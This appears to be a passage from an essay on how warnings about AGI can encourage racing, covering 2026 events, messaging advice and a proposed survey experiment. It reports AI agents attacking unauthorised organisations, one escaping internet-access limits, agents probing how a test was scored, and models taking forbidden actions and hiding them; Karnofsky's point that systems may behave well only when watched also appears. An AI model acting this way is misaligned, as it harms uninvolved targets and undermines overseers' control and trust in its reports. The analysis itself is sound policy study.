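The American government then guarded the capability and denied it to others by strictly limiting who could use Mythos. At the end of June, Anthropic said it had permission to release the model to trusted American organisations, Euronext reports. A rollout abroad followed, but large British banks still had no date for receiving it. An AI adviser to the British government called this a wake-up call, and the governor of the Bank of England asked the United States to be more cooperative. These allies had learned from the warning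 how much they depended on an American company and the officials who supervised it.

Anthropic itself soon released a model of the same class to ordinary users. Fable 5, released on 9 June, has safeguards to stop them from hacking infrastructure. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. In October it offered qualified security professionals three levels of access to its most capable models.

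Yudkowsky and Soares anticipated some of this logic in *Will there be warning shots?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine that a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. Instead of slowing down, AI companies reply that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must rush to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies might also use that to justify building more capable AI, arguing that a more intelligent one would have seen through the trick.

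Anthropic based Project Glasswing on a milder form of this argument, that the capabilities that make a model dangerous also make it invaluable for defence. The company may well be right about software, where a defender can repair a flaw for good. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a country could build excellent defences against misuse and end up closer to a superintelligence that no defence would stop, though they don't deny that defensive AI might work against a terrorist.

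### Agents outside their tests

The incidents of summer 2026 looked more like a loss of control. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI was supposed to have kept the agents apart. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. Anthropic then disclosed, according to the Anadolu Agency, that its own models had breached three organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. One of the models was Mythos 5, the successor to the model Anthropic had withheld in April.

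In these cases, the agents attacked targets that nobody had authorised, but the testers did want them to hack something. The incidents are therefore weaker evidence of rebellion than they sound, and human carelessness plainly contributed. They are still much closer to a loss-of-control warning than to a warning about criminal misuse, because the companies that owned the agents did not want the attacks and failed to prevent them.

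Both companies slowed some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reports that it halted external tests of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

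OpenAI announced a further pause in September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The pause covered all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press connected the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to the *Wall Street Journal*.

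On 12 September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Outside evaluators can find problems, but a company that lets them in can still go as fast as before. Coordinating the industry's pace would slow the race, but it needed everybody's consent. Amodei also wrote that AI had begun to improve itself across the industry, so even his call for restraint signalled that a great prize was getting closer.

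Others wanted to keep going. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. President Trump promised not to slow development, and the accord he signed with six companies set no limit on its speed. The companies that had paused also kept competing. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the hold on its largest training run ended, even though it had just rated the model's hacking skills "Critical", the highest level on its scale. Anthropic released new models on 1 and 22 September.

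### Do the responses differ as expected?

The two kinds of warning differ most clearly in what the companies restricted. In April, Anthropic limited who could use its model, but its own staff had been using an early version since 24 February. The company treated the model as dangerous mainly when outsiders used it. After the summer incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted their own training and testing because the systems had become dangerous even when their developers used them. A company can withhold a model from the public and still develop it at full speed, but pausing training delays development.

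The wider reactions fit as well. After the misuse warning, agencies and banks asked for the model, governments worried about who had it, and Anthropic itself called for a decisive lead. After the agent incidents, leaders of rival companies discussed slowing down together, and the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting accidents. *Red Kraken* is an exception, because it turned OpenAI's accident into an argument about competing with China.

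It would be rash to credit the whole difference to the kind of warning, for several reasons.

Different groups responded to the two warnings. Most of those who asked for Mythos were outsiders with no training run to pause, while most of those who paused in the summer were developers who already had the models. A fair comparison would give both warnings to the same bank, ministry or laboratory.

Anthropic warned of attacks that might happen, whereas the summer's incidents were accidents in which agents broke into real organisations. A company whose agents have done that must worry about lawsuits and investigations as well as AGI. It might have paused just as quickly if a careless employee had caused the damage, or if criminals had used its model to cause it.

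The models of September were more capable than those of April, and each new incident made the next one harder to dismiss. Someone who ignored a warning in spring might have responded to the same warning in autumn. Washington's interest in Mythos also coincided with its dispute with Anthropic, which gave officials other reasons to argue about access.

Restraint can benefit a company commercially. Scarcity made Mythos look valuable, and Anthropic planned to charge for it once the free use ran out. A company near the front also loses little if everyone slows down, because it keeps its place. Zuckerberg, whose company was further behind, was less enthusiastic about a slowdown. This doesn't prove that anyone was insincere, but companies acting out of commercial interest would have done much of the same.

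In April, Anthropic warned both that Mythos could be misused and that it could disobey. The System Card reports rare cases in which Anthropic's models took clearly forbidden actions, and even rarer ones in which they seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic was worried enough to review the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely. The company also said it was "alarming" that the world was heading towards superhuman systems without better safeguards. But the public announcement focused mainly on the model's hacking skills, while the disobedience was mostly covered in a report of over 240 pages. People may have responded to the misuse warning because it was easier to find.

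The summer incidents were warnings about loss of control, but they also suggested a potential for misuse, because agents that break into a well-known company without help have shown that they are good at hacking. In September, the AI Security Institute reported a similarly ambiguous test result. An early version of GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29% of simulated runs, compared with 6% for an earlier OpenAI model. A safety engineer would see a reason to delay the release, but an intelligence agency might see a much better hacking tool and assume that its own staff could make it follow orders.

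## Wording a warning so that it does not advertise an advantage

People who issue warnings can choose which claims to state, which to put first and what to ask for, even though they can't control who reads the warning. Each choice affects a different part of a reader's decision about whether to race.

A writer could start with the control problem. Karnofsky's imaginary friend heard that AI would be powerful and ran off before hearing the rest. A reader who first learns that engineers can't reliably make an AI system do what they want has a reason to doubt the advantage of building one before hearing how powerful it could be. The writer could also say outright that the builder would lose along with everyone else, which the Center for AI Safety's statement leaves readers to infer. Among earlier warnings about weapons, the nuclear winter warning came closest to making this point.

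A warning that describes a feat, such as an AI doing a year of research in a week, may make readers want the system. An example of failure, such as the agent that ignored the coin and went to the coin's old spot, is less likely to have that effect, though some failures also show impressive capabilities, as the Hugging Face attack did. Amodei mostly chose feats in his January 2026 essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his line that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", and Quartz counted 12 uses of the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which most governments would want to own. Bostrom uses the term "evocation hazard" for the risk that a vivid description triggers reactions that dry prose would not.

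Leaving out rivals might also help, since a warning that makes a rival's victory look worse can push a country into racing. Anthropic does the opposite in a policy paper about 2028, where it writes that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development". Readers who accept that can agree with everything Anthropic writes about danger and still want to go faster. But an American official will think of China whether or not the warning mentions it, and may dismiss as naive a writer who leaves it out.

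A warning can also propose a step that its readers can take together. A frightened minister who sees only two choices, building AGI or waiting for a rival to build it, will probably build. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back within a certain range of risk if it expects the other to, so proposing a joint step might matter as much as describing the danger. The step can also carry a reward. After President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, Altman hinted that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

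### Karnofsky's advice

In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), Karnofsky lists messages he wants people to spread and others he thinks are risky on their own. He has mixed feelings about general claims that powerful AI matters enormously and may arrive soon, because many people react by wanting to build it before anyone else does.

He is also wary of people who call AI dangerous without explaining how, or who dwell on the dangers that are easiest to understand. "Dangerous" tends to imply "powerful and important", so these messages can also encourage people to race. They also leave listeners with a vague idea of the danger, so when engineers fix one problem, listeners may decide that the whole risk was smaller than it sounded and want to proceed as fast as possible.

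Karnofsky prefers these messages:

- Misaligned AI could come into conflict with all humans, including the people who built it.
- AI systems could behave deceptively, so evidence that they are safe may be misleading.
- Developers should demonstrate that a powerful system is safe before they deploy it.
- Alignment research is good for society and deserves prestige.
- Companies and other institutions may have to act in unusual ways, such as putting safety ahead of returns to shareholders.
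- The world is not ready for what may be coming.

The message that AI could come into conflict with all humans is the most relevant to racing. Karnofsky thinks it leads people away from wanting to build AGI first and towards "moving slowly and working together". He wants communicators to explain step by step how an AI system could acquire dangerous goals, because otherwise the idea sounds like science fiction.

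The message about deception keeps listeners from becoming more confident that AI can be controlled every time a company reports better test scores. Karnofsky compares AI systems to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while hiding his drug use. If a system misbehaves less after more training, it may have become safer, or it may have become better at behaving well when watched.

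Praise for alignment research could undermine a warning, because a minister who hears that brilliant scientists are working on how to control AGI may conclude that they will succeed. Karnofsky partly guards against this by asking people to explain how each line of research might fail as well as how it might help.

He followed some of his own advice. He called his earlier essay series "the most important century" partly because he expected a hundred-year period to excite would-be racers less than other readers. He raised misalignment before discussing how soon AI might arrive, and he accepted podcast invitations but didn't seek them out, hoping to reach people who would pay close attention. He doesn't claim to have got all the trade-offs right.

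He wants listeners to be able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument, and he expects more from repeated conversations with people who know the speaker than from "viral blasts". This approach suits a series of briefings for an official much better than a public statement, which most people will know only from a headline.

### Making the prize look smaller

Some advocates of cooperation want warnings to stress how little anyone would gain from a race. They argue that developing AI separately would bring countries similar economic benefits to developing it together, but with a far greater risk of war or loss of control. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, subtitled "No Winners, Many Losers", disputes the claim that whoever reaches something like AGI wins.

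Bostrom made a related argument about military research in 2011, in terms that a competitive official might accept. If secrets leak faster as the gap between two countries grows, a country that is already far ahead gains little from rushing, because its discoveries soon reach its rival and both end up with more destructive weapons. It might do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead.

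This argument gives the leader a selfish reason to slow down, but it won't persuade a country that is behind, or one that expects a decisive strategic advantage before its secrets can leak. It is also hard to combine with a warning about disempowerment. A writer who claims both that AGI could overpower humanity and that owning it would bring little advantage has to explain why the owner couldn't use that power. The explanation will usually be that the owner couldn't control the AGI, which the writer still has to argue for.

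### Four warnings, line by line

Published warnings differ widely in what they state about power, control, who would lose and what to do. The four below come from the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, an October 2025 public statement, a July 2026 letter from AI company employees, and the essay Amodei published in September 2026.

| Warning | Power | Control | Who loses | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
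| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Implied | Implied to be impossible for any builder | Everyone | Implied: nobody should build it |
| Superintelligence statement | In the word "superintelligence", with details in a note | Must be established first | Humanity, but only in the note | Prohibit development |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | A far better future, and AI research that may soon run itself | May be lost if progress accelerates | Not stated | Prepare international tools for slowing down |
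| Amodei's essay | Cures, growth and abundance | At risk from haste, but achievable with care | Not stated directly | Slow down, admit evaluators and coordinate |

"If Anyone" in the book title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rules out exceptions for careful engineers and friendly governments. Tan's saviour premium depends on a state thinking it would be more careful than its rival, and a reader who believes the title can't think that. "Builds It" implies that somebody could build it but doesn't describe anything it would do for its owner, and "Everyone Dies" includes the builder.

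The title contains no instruction. If a rival is certain to build AGI and nobody can control it, racing and holding back have the same result, so a government that believed the title would have no reason to race. It would have a strong reason to stop the rival, but the title leaves open whether to do that by treaty or by military force.

The Future of Life Institute organised a statement on superintelligence that begins with a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The word "superintelligence" is the only reference to power in the statement proper. The ban would remain until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be done "safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". These conditions imply that developers have yet to establish control, and one company's announcement of progress wouldn't satisfy them. They also imply that development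 might be allowed later, which could encourage a laboratory to prepare for it.

The sentence doesn't specify who would impose the ban. An official who feared a rival would worry about a ban in their own country, but might not worry about a worldwide one.

A note published with the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) reveals more of the prize by saying that leading companies aim to build, within a decade, systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its list of concerns includes disempowerment and extinction but also "national security risks", the phrase most likely to make a defence official think of China. However, the note begins by distinguishing superintelligence from AI tools, which it says could bring health and prosperity. Readers who mainly want cures and growth can therefore support the ban without giving those up.

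More than 50,000 people had signed, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, including faith leaders, artists and Prince Harry. Signatures from people like these are weaker evidence that superintelligence is feasible or valuable than signatures from the heads of AI labs who signed the 2023 statement.

The 1,224 original signatories of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" work for the companies building the technology. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the letter and a clause-by-clause critique by Soares.

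The employees begin with the benefits, writing that AI "could help create a dramatically better future". Soares objects to this opening because experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He argues that if engineers disagreed like that about the risk of a bridge collapsing, nobody would begin by describing how it improves the commute, and the authorities would close it.

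The employees then report that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". In some versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, this sort of information about the state of the race raises the danger. The rest of the passage warns of "a real risk" that progress accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". "Our" could mean humanity's, although an American reader might think of American laboratories. The employees never state that the winning company or country would be ruined too. Micah Carroll of OpenAI did so in his own comment on signing, where he feared that "no nation will win, and we will all lose together".

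The letter is stronger on cooperation. Its signatories explain that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development. At least some journalists understood this pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing agreement that progress may have to slow but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

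Fortune (2026) found the letter's language careful and slightly vague. Mowshowitz thinks it had to be to get so many signatures. Soares would have preferred a warning that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agrees with him on the substance, but thinks the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. A blunt letter from a few outsiders advertises AGI less than a mild one from more than a thousand people who build it, but officials are also less likely to read the blunt one.

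*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with the benefits of AI, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. Two paragraphs later, Amodei explains why Anthropic builds AI. Not building it, he writes, "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". "In the hands of" normally describes a tool, so the phrase implies that an authoritarian government could control AI, and it makes holding back look like surrender.

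Amodei adds that "building it too fast is reckless", a point about the builder's own haste that is central to several race models. But he then describes Anthropic's attempt to prove that a company can build AI carefully and also succeed commercially. A reader who trusts Anthropic more than its competitors could conclude that Anthropic should stay in front.

Later passages focus more on failure. Amodei writes that self-improving AI could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems", and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". He describes the agents in the Hugging Face attack as a fanatical collective whose members sacrificed themselves for the group, which is not behaviour an employer would want. He then gives readers something to do by proposing outside evaluators and coordination. He also promises that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "the United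 States' lead in AI".

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes the measures meant to protect that lead, including restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft. These measures probably made the essay easier for American officials to accept, but they also showed Chinese officials that the proposed slowdown would keep China behind.

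The essay persuaded neither government. Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley* reports that Trump called AI a "Golden Goose" and claimed that only China was happy about the opposition to AI and data centres. China's state-run *Global Times* quoted experts who complained that presenting AI as a contest over national security could turn safety into a geopolitical issue. Different wording might not have helped, because Trump's policy of American dominance was older than the essay and Chinese officials had their own reasons to distrust an American company that supported chip controls.

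Amodei was more explicit in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls for laws to limit how fast AI improves itself, but also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it, and that his company's strategy requires him to believe it. If Amodei is right, his claim gives careful developers a good reason to continue, but it also gives every developer that considers itself careful a reason to race.

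### What wording cannot hide

Even the book title, which mentions no armies, cures or scientific discoveries, conveys that AGI would be powerful. Careful wording may keep that power from being the most memorable part of a warning, but it can't stop readers from inferring it.

Stressing the loss of control has its own difficulty, because nobody has established that AGI would be uncontrollable. Aguirre argues in *Control Inversion* that superintelligence would be, while Amodei believes that people can build AI safely. If a warning presents loss of control as certain, readers who find that implausible may discount all of it. If somebody later built an AGI that seemed to obey, people who had called this impossible would lose credibility, perhaps just as the danger was increasing.

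A strong claim can still influence people who mostly disbelieve it. In the one-actor example, the government puts the chance of control at 0.7 and would gain or lose 100. Suppose an expert then tells it that control is impossible. If the government thinks there is a 20% chance that the expert is right, its estimate falls to 0.56 and it still builds. At 30%, its estimate falls to 0.49 and it holds back. A more modest expert who put the chance of control at 0.49 would have the same effect if the government fully believed them. So the choice between a strong claim and a modest one depends on how much credibility the writer would lose by making the strong one. The writer also has to believe the claim, or the warning is dishonest.

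In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares rejects the more drastic strategy of hiding concerns about superintelligence behind safer subjects, such as lost jobs or terrorists who use chatbots. He and Yudkowsky give four reasons. First, people notice when someone is manipulating them, and arguments about issues the speaker considers secondary tend to sound wrong. Second, hiding the concern is probably unnecessary, because officials respond better to direct conversation. Third, laws against deepfakes or bioterrorism won't stop companies from building superintelligence. Fourth, there may not be time to lead people gradually from familiar dangers to strange ones.

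As evidence that officials will listen, Soares describes dinners at which people worried about AI brought up terrorism. An elected official replied that he was far more afraid that somebody could create self-improving AI within three years and that it might wipe out humanity. The story supports the claim that some officials already understand loss of control. But it doesn't show what this official wanted to do about it, and politicians who agree to dine with AI campaigners are probably more receptive than most.

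Soares's argument also leaves writers considerable freedom in wording. He opposes changing the subject, but a writer who speaks openly about extinction can still begin with control and leave out the "country of geniuses." Careful wording conflicts with openness only when a writer omits something that readers would want to know. For example, an official who asks whether AGI would be militarily useful and gets an evasive answer can infer that it probably would be.

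Bostrom points out that concealing an idea can make it look valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. If a campaign sent its members a private memo advising them never to mention AGI's power, and a journalist found it, readers would remember the memo better than the warnings.

AI companies have even less room for selective wording, because many people already doubt their motives. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies dismissed the September warnings as overblown or self-serving. A company that promotes AI's power to investors can hardly leave it out when addressing governments.

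### An experiment that could measure the effect

None of the message experiments described earlier tested whether a warning about AGI makes people want their own side to build it first. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same short warning that AGI might cause a catastrophe, then adding different sentences for different groups. One addition would be about power, for example that AGI could outperform every human expert and defeat any army. The other would be that nobody knows how to make such a system obey its builder. Four equal groups would respectively read both additions, only the one about power, only the one about control, and neither. Neutral sentences would keep the texts the same length.

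Afterwards, everyone would rate how dangerous AGI is and how much they want their own country to build it first. They should also rate how powerful AGI would be and how likely its builder is to control it, because people who read nothing explicit about power may infer it from the danger. Researchers could also ask what they would want if every other country agreed to stop, which would help separate people who want the advantage of having AGI from people who only fear a rival getting it.

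The invented numbers below illustrate possible results for the wish to build first. They give each group's average relative to the group that read neither addition, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

| | Control problem not explained | Control problem explained |
|---|---|---|
| Power not described | 0 | −0.1 |
| Power described | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Here, describing AGI's power makes people keener to race only if they hear nothing about the control problem. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one addition depends on the other. This result would support the advice to explain the control problem, and would also suggest that writers who explain it needn't hide AGI's power. If describing power raised the wish to build first by 0.2 in both columns, explaining control would not have reduced that effect.

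The study would need about 3,136 people, 784 in each of its four groups, to detect an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations. This assumes the usual standard of at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Detecting a difference of that size between two groups takes only about 392 people in each. An interaction takes more because it is a difference between two differences, and each adds its own random error. With only 196 people in each of the four groups, researchers would still have an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of 0.2 from either addition, but they would miss an interaction of that size about seven times out of ten.

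Researchers could recruit 3,136 members of the public, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than three times as many for their three studies, but they could not recruit that many security officials. If they split 50 officials, about as many people as played RAND's Robot Insurgency, into two groups, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, four times as large as with the public sample.

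A second stage could test Karnofsky's fear about premature good news. A few weeks later, the researchers would show every participant the same report of a company's progress on alignment and ask the questions again. If he is right, people who had read only that AGI was dangerous would become more eager to build it than people who had also read why control might fail.
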